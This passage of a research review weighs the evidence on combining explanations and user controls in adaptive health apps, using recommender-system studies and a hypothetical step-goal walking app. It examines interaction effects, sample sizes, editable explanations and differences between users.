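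In the first row, the interaction is 4.1 − 3.5 − 3.2 + 3.0 = 0.4, because reasons raise trust by 0.6 points with control and by 0.2 without it. In the last row, reasons raise trust by 0.2 points without control but lower it by 0.4 with it, so the interaction is −0.6.

Users trust the combination most in both of the first two rows, so a study that finds the highest trust there hasn't shown that the features strengthen each other. A negative interaction can also mislead. If control alone brings average trust to 4.7 out of 5, adding explanations can raise it by at most 0.3 points, so the features will seem to replace each other even if they don't for users.

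Interactions also need larger samples than main effects. The main effect of reasons is the average of the two gains, 0.2 and 0.6, and the interaction is the difference between them, so both equal 0.4. The interaction is estimated less precisely, because averaging two uncertain numbers reduces the uncertainty and subtracting one from the other increases it. With n people per version and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is σ/√n for the main effect and 2σ/√n for the interaction. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so an interaction needs four times the sample of a main effect of the same size.

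If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, researchers need about 200 people in total for an 80% chance of finding a significant main effect, and about 780 for the same chance of finding a significant interaction. An interaction of 0.2 points would require more than 3,100. Studies in which everyone tries all four versions need fewer people, but they still need roughly four times as many to detect the interaction as to detect the main effect.

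Many studies test explanations and controls only as a bundle, so they can't measure how the two interact. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), perceived control averaged 2.77 for the recommender systems people already used and 4.51 for a prototype that was both more transparent and more controllable. How much each feature contributed to the increase is unknown. One participant warned that a platform promising clarity and control would cause more frustration if it then performed badly. *CourseQ* added explanations and an interactive display to a university course recommender. Users who found the system more transparent, or interacted with it more, tended to trust it more, but the new interface had no significant direct effect on trust.

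### An experiment with recipes

Few health studies vary explanations and controls separately, so there is very little direct evidence on how the two interact in adaptive health software. Starke, El Majjodi and Trattner (2022), in *Boosting Health?*, came fairly close with an experiment on recipe recommendations. Their 244 participants in Great Britain each chose one recipe from a personalised list of ten, half of which were relatively healthy.

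The researchers varied how people told the system what they liked. Some rated ten recipes, and the system inferred their tastes. Others filled in a form stating how many calories, ingredients and servings they wanted and how long they had to cook. The researchers also varied whether the recommended recipes carried traffic-light labels for fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt. People in the label group read a page explaining the labels before they saw them.

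The labels led people to choose healthier recipes. On a scale from 4 (healthiest) to 12, the average choice improved from 8.65 to 7.98 (p = 0.001). The labels' effect did not differ significantly between the form and the ratings (interaction F = 1.25, corresponding to p ≈ 0.26).

This is weak evidence on whether explanations and overrides would strengthen each other in the walking app. The form is a kind of customisation, but people could also influence the list by rating recipes, so the experiment had no version without user control. The two methods also used different algorithms, so people chose from different recipes. The labels explained what was in the food, not why the system had recommended it. Participants had no adjustment to reverse, and Starke and colleagues didn't measure trust.

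The labels improved people's choices without significantly changing how satisfied they were, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the benefit. People who filled in the form could state exactly what they wanted, but they found it harder to choose and were less satisfied than people who rated recipes. The researchers suggest that the form's simpler algorithm may have matched people's tastes less well.

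### Sliders and charts

The clearest two-by-two test of explanations and controls comes from software that recommends people to meet at academic conferences. Tsai and Brusilovsky write in *The effects of controllability and explainability in a social recommender system* that "little is known about how these approaches work together", even for recommender systems in general. Tsai (2019) describes their experiment in detail in *Controllability and Explainability in a Hybrid Social Recommender System*.

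The software scored each conference attendee on four kinds of similarity to the user, such as shared research topics and co-authors. The controls were four sliders that changed how much each kind of similarity counted and immediately reordered the list. The explanations were charts behind an icon next to each name, including a network diagram of the co-authors who linked the user to that person. Fifty graduate students used all four versions of the software and rated each one.

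| Average rating | Neither | Sliders | Explanations | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.84 (probably about 4.5) | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.63 | −0.10 (probably about −0.4) |
| Transparency | 4.16 | 4.81 | 5.66 | 5.74 | −0.57 |
| Perceived control | 4.84 | 5.66 | 5.18 | 5.94 | −0.06 |

The published trust rating for the version with neither feature is probably a misprint. Its average and standard deviation are identical to those for perceived control. They also don't fit the reported test result for trust (F = 9.77), though an average of about 4.5 would.

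The version with both features had the highest ratings, and Tsai concludes that the features have the strongest impact together. But all three interaction effects are negative, which suggests that the features partly replaced each other. Explanations raised perceived transparency by 1.50 points without the sliders and by 0.93 with them. A likely reason is that people who move a slider and watch the list change are already learning how the software works. The medication assistant in You and Zhou's study showed a similar pattern, with higher transparency ratings for the versions that gave users more control over the same feedback.

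These interactions may be due to chance. Tsai's comparisons between versions don't test them, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.11 for transparency. That calculation treats the four ratings from each student as if they came from different people, so a proper test might give a clearer answer.

The design has two other weaknesses. All four versions showed coloured bars that broke down each person's score, so even the version with "neither" feature included some explanation. Each version always used data from its own year of the conference, so the students may have preferred the combination partly because they liked the attendees from 2018 more than those from 2015.

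People's behavior gives a different impression from what they said. In one task, they had to find varied speakers for a seminar. On average, they chose 13% of the ten highest-ranked people with neither feature, 10% with explanations, 18% with sliders and 20% with both. Explanations led people further down the list when they had no sliders to reorder it, but not when they did, an interaction of +5 percentage points. We would expect this if explanations help people use a control. But there was no independent measure of who would make a good speaker, so the result doesn't show that anyone chose better.

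### Why a study might find that the effects simply add

*Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders* (Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2012) reports a larger experiment and describes the effects as additive. Its 267 participants received music recommendations based on what their Facebook friends liked. Some could first adjust the weight given to each friend, some could adjust the weight given to each band they liked, and the rest had no control. All participants then saw either a plain list of recommendations or a graph linking each recommendation to the friends and bands behind it.

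Control and the graph each made the system easier to understand. People who understood it better felt more in control, rated the recommendations more highly and were more satisfied. The study didn't measure trust in the system.

Participants adjusted the weights before they saw the graph and couldn't go back, which made it hard for the features to strengthen each other. Someone who learned from the graph that a friend with poor taste was behind half the list could no longer override that friend's influence. The researchers separated the stages to isolate the effect of each feature, and proposed studying an interactive version later. In the walking app, the equivalent would be a settings page that the walker fills in once, followed by daily reasons for goals she can't change.

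The order may also explain why control didn't make people study the recommendations for longer. Those who had adjusted the weight given to their friends spent about 23 seconds less on the recommendations than those without control, and those who had adjusted the bands spent about 11 seconds less. Both groups had already spent time on the controls, and had no decision left to make that might have given them a reason to study the graph. With about 45 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate interaction.

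### Signs of overload

Several studies suggest that adding explanations to a controllable system can have drawbacks. Westphal, Vössing and colleagues (2023), in *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration*, ran three experiments in which people worked with an AI system's recommendations. Letting people adjust the recommendations increased their trust, understanding and compliance. Explanations helped them follow the system's reasoning but made the task more complex, and could reduce trust and compliance, depending on how well the person coped with complex tasks.

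In an earlier study with 33 people, Tsai and Brusilovsky added explanations to a system with sliders (*Explaining recommendations in an interactive hybrid social recommender*). Users found the system easier to understand but felt less in control of it. But in the later experiment with 50 students, perceived control was slightly higher with both features (5.94) than with sliders alone (5.66), though Tsai doesn't report that difference as significant.

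The 50 students also wrote short reasons for choosing each person. In *User Feedback in Controllable and Explainable Social Recommender Systems*, Tsai and Brusilovsky analysed 829 of these statements. Students wrote less when they had explanations without sliders, and the researchers think this is because the charts took mental effort. They argue that extra explanations are worth having only when a decision has high stakes and users need them. When students had both features, they made more use of the sliders.

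The evidence for overload in this case is weak. The difference in statement length was borderline (p = 0.10 after correction), and a short statement could also mean that the choice was easy. People wrote more with both features than with explanations alone, whereas overload from the combination should have made them write less. They also didn't take longer with both features, averaging 533 seconds in the first task, compared with 633 with sliders alone and 614 with explanations alone, although these differences weren't significant.

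One way to avoid overload is to let users choose how much explanation they get. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* compared a system that always gave little information, one that always gave a lot, and one that let users choose the amount. Trust was slightly higher when users chose than when they always got little (d = 0.24, about a quarter of a standard deviation), but no different from when they always got a lot, so choosing added no detectable trust beyond what the information provided. The choice could still be worth offering to a walker who wants a full explanation on some days and none on others.

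### Reasons the user can question

Some software combines the two features more closely by letting users interact with the explanation. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) tested this with a simulated loan-approval game. Participants' average trust was 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.51 with a list of the most important factors, 3.87 with a more detailed account, and 4.22 with an interactive explanation that let them ask what would have changed the decision.

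Only 15 people took part, an average of fewer than four for each kind of explanation. A study would normally need about 180 people to detect a medium-sized difference between four groups. The experiment also can't show whether explanations and control interact, because it had no version with control but no explanation. The interactive group could ask what would change a decision, but asking didn't change it, so the group mainly gained information.

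The most worrying result is that participants were more accepting of a deliberately flawed version of the AI when they could follow or question its reasoning. This version was right about 65% of the time instead of 90%. If a larger study confirmed the result, it would mean that interactive explanations can raise trust in unreliable software.

### Reasons the user can correct

An *editable explanation* goes further by letting the user correct the stated reason, and the software changes its adjustment to match. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes give the example of Amazon in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*. Amazon labels some recommendations "Because you bought" and lets customers say whether it should use that purchase for future recommendations. This helps someone who bought a gift and now gets recommendations suited to the recipient.

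In the walking app, it could work like this:

1. The app displays "Lowered because you slept 4 h 50 min", and the walker taps the figure.
2. She changes it to 7 h 30 min, because the wristband slipped off during the night.
3. The app runs its rule again. She no longer counts as poorly rested, so her goal returns to 8,000.
4. The app marks the original reading as faulty and leaves it out of her sleep average and any future training data.

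An ordinary undo button would also restore the goal, but the false reading would stay in the app's records. If the app used her average sleep over several days, the same error could lower tomorrow's goal too. Correcting the reading removes the cause, but it requires both an explanation that shows her the reading and a control that lets her change it. Explanations and controls therefore seem most likely to strengthen each other in this case. A good test would compare an editable reason with the same reason next to an ordinary undo button, and count how many wrong adjustments users fix and how often the same error returns.

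Researchers have paid little attention to combining explanations with user controls. Jannach and colleagues cite a review of more than 200 papers on explanations, only seven of which focused on letting users tell the system it was wrong.

Some explanations are not suitable for editing. Jannach and colleagues point out that users can correct little in a description of the system's general strategy, but much more in the inputs behind a particular recommendation. Attributions are also awkward to edit, because the walker can't tell from the number of steps attributed to short sleep what her goal would be after a normal night. The app should therefore show the new goal before she confirms a correction.

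An unfaithful explanation causes a worse problem, because correcting it has no effect on the adjustment. If the app cited the walker's sleep but lowered the goal because of a packed calendar, the goal would stay at 6,500 after she corrected her sleep figure, though she would at least know not to trust the explanation.

Users can also enter false corrections. A walker who slept badly but wants her usual goal might claim to have slept eight hours, much as some people with diabetes enter carbohydrates they haven't eaten to get more insulin. The app would give her the goal she wanted, but it would also store false data about how far she walks after a good night's sleep. She would have less reason to misreport her sleep if the app also offered a plain override, such as "The sleep figure is right, but keep 8,000."

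Offering both options would also help the developer learn why users refuse adjustments, which an undo button alone can't show. If the walker corrects the reason, she may need a better sensor or a tighter strap. If she accepts the reason but keeps her old goal, the app should probably ask before changing it.

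## How experience, ability and preference change the effects

An editable reason helps the walker only if she knows she can tap the sleep figure, understands enough to judge it, has the energy to correct it, and wants to. People differ in all four respects, and an app that mistakes one obstacle for another will offer the wrong help.

| Difference | What it affects in the walking app | How it changes |
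|---|---|---|
| Experience with technology | Whether she guesses that she can edit the figure | Over months, usually upwards |
| Knowledge of her illness | Whether she can tell that 6,500 steps is too many after heart surgery | Over months, but a new diagnosis can set her back |
| Capacity on the day | Whether she can read the screen and concentrate | Within hours |
| Liking for control or detail | Whether she wants to deal with it at all | Slowly, though it may depend on the task |

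Age has some connection with all four factors, but it isn't a reliable substitute for them. Some of the older adults who preferred a fully automatic medication assistant mentioned the small screen or having less to remember. These reasons concern capacity, so larger text or a spoken message might have changed their answer.

Wang, Khalajzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive User Interfaces for Software Supporting Chronic Disease*, similarly distinguish knowledge, involvement, experience with health apps, and health condition. Interviewees who saw themselves as experts in their own illness were keener to explore an app's options, while Wang and colleagues report that people with severe symptoms wanted simplicity. These groups can overlap. For example, someone who has had diabetes for thirty years may know which setting to change but feel too ill that day to change it.

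### Experience with technology

Explanations may mainly help people who are already competent with AI. *Is explanation the cure?* (Chenyue Wang, 2026), a dissertation on recommender systems, tested an explanation in a news recommender that covered both the particular recommendation and how the system worked in general. On average, people who got the explanation understood the system better than those who got none. But the gain went mainly to people with more AI competence, which the dissertation defines as knowledge of AI, skill in using it and a positive attitude towards it. In some cases, they also trusted the system more. People with less competence generally showed no comparable gain in understanding, and their trust hardly changed.

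A rise in the average score can hide a widening gap between more and less competent users. Suppose an explanation raises the more competent half of users from 60 to 75 on a test of understanding and leaves the other half at 40. The average rises from 50 to 57.5, but the gap between the halves grows from 20 points to 35. Chenyue Wang also found that AI competence varies with age, education and social position, and warned that giving everyone the same explanation could add to existing inequality.

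The result may not carry over to health apps. News readers were learning about an algorithm, whereas a health app user needs no knowledge of AI to understand "Lowered because you slept 4 h 50 min". A list of attributions would probably produce a wider gap between users who know more about AI and those who know less. The trust result is also partly circular, because people who already like AI score higher on competence and might respond more warmly to an AI system.

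Experience also affects whether people notice that an app has consulted them. Penn State's *User control and transparency are key to trusting personalized mobile apps* describes a study in which 302 people used one of several versions of a prototype that recommended eco-friendly shops. In one version, users chose the type of shop and its distance from menus, while another inferred their preferences. Other versions varied in how much they disclosed about the app's use of data. People who felt consulted found the app more trustworthy and easier to use.

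Experienced users were better at distinguishing the version that asked them from the one that inferred. They also felt that clear information about data made up for not being asked, so for them an explanation partly replaced control. The researchers advise making both the explanation and the control more obvious for less experienced users, since a question does little to build trust if people don't recognise it as a choice. Penn State gives no effect sizes, and choosing a shop has much less serious consequences than choosing a dose.

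Control can motivate users as well as reassure them. Wang and colleagues cite Sundar and Marathe (2010) for the idea that control gives users a sense of ownership and agency. But inexperienced users may not get these benefits from a page of settings. Several older people in the interviews were afraid of changing something by accident, and one said she would explore more confidently if the app kept all such controls in one place.

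### Knowledge of the illness

Knowing about an illness can make people harder to convince. In the symptom-checker study, an explanation based on symptoms inspired less trust for migraine than for a rarer disease. Such knowledge also affects whether people check what the software tells them. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, asked 57 people to judge health statements as true or false with the help of an AI search tool. Some of the tool's answers were wrong, but all participants could open its sources. Part of the design compared a warm, informal version of the tool with a formal, scientific one.

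People with high health literacy, the ability to find and use health information, clicked on sources more often than people with low health literacy when the tool was friendly, but less often when it was scientific. Degachi and colleagues suggest that people with low health literacy found the scientific answers hard to follow and went to the sources for help. If so, plainer wording could make an explanation easier to understand but also make people less likely to check it.

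The evidence for that warning is thin. Only 17 people were in the low-literacy group, and most participants never opened a source. The analysis also assumed that the variance in the number of checks equalled the mean, but the mean was 3.6 and the variance about 58, because four people checked more than twenty times each. Ignoring such a spread makes chance differences look significant. The researchers found no effect of tone or literacy on how often people relied on the tool or answered correctly.

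Participants could also make mistakes after reading a correct answer. One read that headache and fatigue were symptoms of a condition, reasoned that these could cause dizziness, and wrongly marked dizziness as a symptom. That person needed to know more about the illness or to have the app state the conclusion directly, so more information about the AI wouldn't have helped.

### Liking for detail

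*Need for cognition* is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. In the chronic-pain study by Szymanski and colleagues, people who scored high on it rated the fullest explanation lower. Participants answered six questions about their thinking habits before using the logbook. The table shows how much their ratings changed, on a 100-point scale, when the app combined text and visuals.

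| Rating | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +1.9 | −4.0 |
| Transparency | +1.9 | −3.7 |
| Usefulness | +1.6 | −3.9 |

Szymanski and colleagues cite earlier research on music recommendations, in which people who enjoy thinking benefited from explanations mainly when a recommendation surprised them. Most people in the pain study agreed with the advice, so they may not have needed the extra material.

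These differences are small, about 0.3 standard deviations for trust. The p-values lie between 0.02 and 0.04, and the researchers made ten such comparisons, across five ratings and two personality traits. None would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Shortening explanations for thoughtful users on this evidence would also go against their stated preference, since both groups preferred the combination about equally.

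The other trait, how easily a person is satisfied, made far more difference. People who scored high on it gave the explanations an average trust rating of 72, compared with 56 among those who scored low. This difference was much larger than the effect of explanation format. A company that compares trust ratings between two groups of users therefore needs to assign people at random. Otherwise, it may attribute higher ratings to its explanations when one group was simply easier to satisfy.

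### What people with chronic diseases asked for

The two reports by Wang and colleagues give the fullest account of what patients want from adaptation. The researchers built a prototype health app that could simplify its wording, rearrange its screens, and change its navigation or features. Fifteen people tried it in focus groups and seven in interviews, after watching a video that explained each change. Most had type 2 diabetes or a mental health condition, and 17 of the 22 had a university degree.

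Participants disagreed about explanations. Six wanted a detailed account of how their data had led to a change, and one of them valued being able to check it. Another saw no point in explanations if he couldn't control what the app suggested. Two others warned that complicated explanations could confuse people or distract them from what they had opened the app to do. Participants also disagreed about seeing poor readings. Some didn't want constant reminders of them, while a woman with anxiety and insomnia said that tracking hers made her feel "proactive and empowered".

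One woman aged between 65 and 74, who had type 2 diabetes, opposed full automation and wanted to set how much the app could change by itself, but she was also frustrated by constant interruptions asking her to choose. She wanted to customise the app without having to confirm each change, so asking her permission more often would have made her more frustrated. Others said that their treatment already required many decisions and that extra ones tired them.

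Of the 90 people surveyed, 54% wanted to share control of adaptation with the system, and most of the rest wanted it to be automatic. With a sample this small, the true figure for shared control could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 65%. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between these answers and age, nationality, education or illness, but they could easily have missed one, because only 24 respondents were 45 or older and only seven chose manual control. Everyone surveyed had used health apps, and just over half were under 35, so the results are weak evidence about people who find such apps too difficult to start using.

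"Shared" control could also mean several things. An app might ask before changing a goal, or change it and offer an undo button. The survey was about adapting an app's interface, so it can't show which arrangement people would want for an insulin dose.

Age and illness predicted some of what people wanted the app to adapt. People aged 45 and over had nearly six times the odds of wanting to use it in more than one way, such as by voice as well as touch. But the sample was too small for many of the comparisons. In the analysis of which data people wanted the app to use, one odds ratio was 137 with a p-value of 0.999, which usually means that almost everyone in a small group gave the same answer.

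### From wishes to guidelines

Wang and colleagues turned these findings and earlier research into nine guidelines. Four deal directly with how much an app should explain and how much it should leave to the user.

| Guideline | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Control | Gather the settings in one place. Let users turn each kind of adaptation on or off, schedule it, or try it in small steps. |
| Support | Introduce adaptations with a short tutorial and explain them as they happen. Offer presets, such as a "low-energy mode" with fewer notifications. |
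| Capability | Find out early how confident users are with technology and with managing their health. Offer modes for poor sight, limited movement or difficulty concentrating. |
| Willingness | Offer an active mode for people who want to choose their settings and a passive mode that chooses for them. |

The other five cover the user's illness, habits of use, caregivers, the size of each change, and privacy.

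The most useful idea here is to separate capability from willingness. A user with a hand tremor may very much want to set her own walking goal, and passive mode would take that choice away when she only needs bigger buttons. Another user may find the settings easy to use but have no interest in them. The original guidelines put both capability and willingness under "user involvement", but Wang and colleagues split them after participants found that heading confusing.

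Twenty of the focus group and interview participants commented on the first version of the guidelines, and 43 software practitioners commented on the second. Of the practitioners, 91% said they would rather use these guidelines than existing ones. However, 40% had two years' experience or less, and only a third had worked on software for chronic diseases. The practitioners rated support as critical but put capability and willingness in the lowest of three levels of importance. Developers who follow that order will work on tutorials before finding out which users need them.

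The researchers then tested the final version on four diabetes apps. One evaluator applied the new guidelines and found 33 problems, with an average severity of 3.2 out of 5. A second evaluator applied an established set of usability guidelines and found 49, with an average severity of 1.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that their guidelines are better at finding serious problems. But each evaluator used only one set and rated the severity of their own findings, so the difference could equally have arisen because one evaluator was stricter than the other.

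User reviews gave some independent support for the idea that one level of control won't suit everyone. One of the apps, Gluroo, lets people rearrange menus, notifications and displays. Some reviewers praised this flexibility, while others found the interface overwhelming. The app serves both patients and the relatives who monitor them, but shows both groups the same screens. The reviews don't show that following the guidelines would help, and Wang and colleagues recommend long-term trials to find out whether doing so improves health or keeps people using an app.

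### When preference and benefit differ

A survey of preferences can't show what would help people make better decisions. Szymanski and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which people without expertise preferred one kind of explanation but performed worse with it without realizing. In the recipe experiment, too, satisfaction did not reliably indicate which version led to better choices.

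Preferences still matter, because people can abandon an app they dislike. Suppose that walkers who prefer automatic adjustments end up with the right goal on 70 days in 100 when the app sets it alone, and on 78 when the app consults them first. If the questions annoy 15% of them enough to delete the app, and they get no benefit afterwards, the average with consultation falls to about 66 days. Any dropout above about 10% would cancel the gain. A useful trial would record each person's preference, randomly assign them to automatic adjustment or consultation, and measure both their decisions and whether they kept using the app.

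Settings that suit a user can also stop suiting them as their health changes. One of the practitioners who reviewed the guidelines described a user with full mobility who needs no special settings at first. As the illness progresses, the user needs them more but becomes less able or less willing to set them up.

Fluctuating illness causes the same problem over a shorter time. Suppose the walker has a condition that flares up one day in five. On ordinary days she wants the full reason for her goal and several controls, but during a flare-up she wants one line of explanation and one button. An app that always uses her ordinary preference will suit her on 80% of days but fail her whenever she is ill.

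### Fitting explanations and controls to the user

The simplest approach is layered detail, with a short reason on the screen and more behind a tap. Szymanski and colleagues recommend it as a compromise between people who want text, visuals or both, and it doesn't require guessing the user's personality. But it relies on people asking for more detail when they need it. In the AI search experiment, 38 of the 57 participants opened no source at all. One participant was satisfied because the tool had supplied links, even though they hadn't looked at them, so the links worked rather like a placebic explanation. A fact that could reveal a mistake, such as the hours of sleep used to lower a goal, should therefore be in the first layer.

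Defaults suit people who don't want to make choices, but many others will keep defaults they don't want. If the walking app shared control by default and its users had the same preferences as the survey respondents, 54% would start with the setting they wanted. If a tenth of the rest changed the setting, about 59% would have the one they wanted. One man in the interviews took a year to notice the adaptation feature in his mental health app because it was hard to find in the settings.

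Setting different defaults for different groups can introduce stereotypes. Wang and colleagues suggest short cultural assessments, with passive mode as the default for people from cultures that tend to avoid uncertainty. Their survey doesn't support this, since nationality didn't significantly predict how much control people wanted. Even where national averages differ, they are a poor guide to how much control a person with a particular illness wants.

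Asking users at the start avoids guessing from group membership, and the shop experiment suggests that people may trust an app more for having consulted them. But the first day is often a bad time to ask. Most people in the interviews preferred to get used to the app first, though a few who knew their illness well wanted to set everything up immediately. One interviewee thought early choices would overwhelm someone with a new diagnosis. New users may also misjudge their own skill, as people did in the insulin simulation when they felt they understood the algorithm but couldn't predict its doses any better.

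Some people have no preference until they see the options. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, studied software that builds a screen for a task and adds small prompts inviting the user to change it, such as a question mark or an alternative layout. Twelve people rated the preferences that these prompts brought up, and said that 63% had not been on their minds until they saw the prompt. A health app might do better to ask one question when it first matters, then ask again after a change in treatment or a bad week.

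Software that learns preferences from behaviour can ask people fewer questions, but behaviour is easy to misread. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study responded to only 42% of the prompts, yet they found the prompts they ignored almost exactly as welcome as those they used (3.97 and 3.98 out of 5). Some felt that seeing an alternative and not using it confirmed that they liked what they already had. A walking app that stopped explaining its goals because a user never tapped the explanations could be removing something she reads every morning.

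Three of the participants then used the software for several days while it built a profile of how each liked to be asked. A person's own history was little better than everyone's combined history at predicting whether they would respond to a prompt, and for one of the three it was slightly worse. It was more useful for predicting how they would feel about being asked. All three broadly recognised themselves in their profiles and wanted sliders to correct the profiles. They preferred one profile that they could adjust for particular tasks to a separate profile for each task.

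That design is sensible, but the evidence that people have stable profiles is weaker than it looks. Differences between the 12 people accounted for 35% to 48% of the variation in their responses, but with three sessions per person, random data would give about 31%. Differences between tasks accounted for 3% to 15%, compared with about 6% for random data. None of the differences was statistically significant. The tasks were also activities such as planning and writing, and nobody's capacity changed because of illness.

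People sometimes falsify their health data, which further complicates adaptation. The woman who wanted settings without interruptions admitted that she occasionally "fakes some data" to make her reports look good. An app that learned from those entries would adapt as if she were healthier than she is.

A caregiver can notice things that don't show up in a questionnaire or log, such as a worsening tremor, and can change settings that the user finds difficult. One woman in the interviews bought a smartwatch for her mother, who was almost 80 and lived alone in another country, and used a phone app to follow her activity. Wang and colleagues propose an access code that lets a caregiver change settings, which then lock again. They also recommend recording who changed what and letting the user decide what the caregiver sees.

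Caregivers misjudge people too. Their priorities may differ from the patient's, and doing everything for someone can make them less independent. In reviews of the diabetes apps, one user complained that a partner "doesn't need to know every single detail", and another couldn't always tell whose readings were in the log. An app that learned from such a shared account could adapt to the wrong person. Even a careful helper can remove something important. If the walker's daughter hides the line about sleep to reduce clutter, her mother will find the app easier to read but won't be able to see that her goal fell because the wristband slipped.
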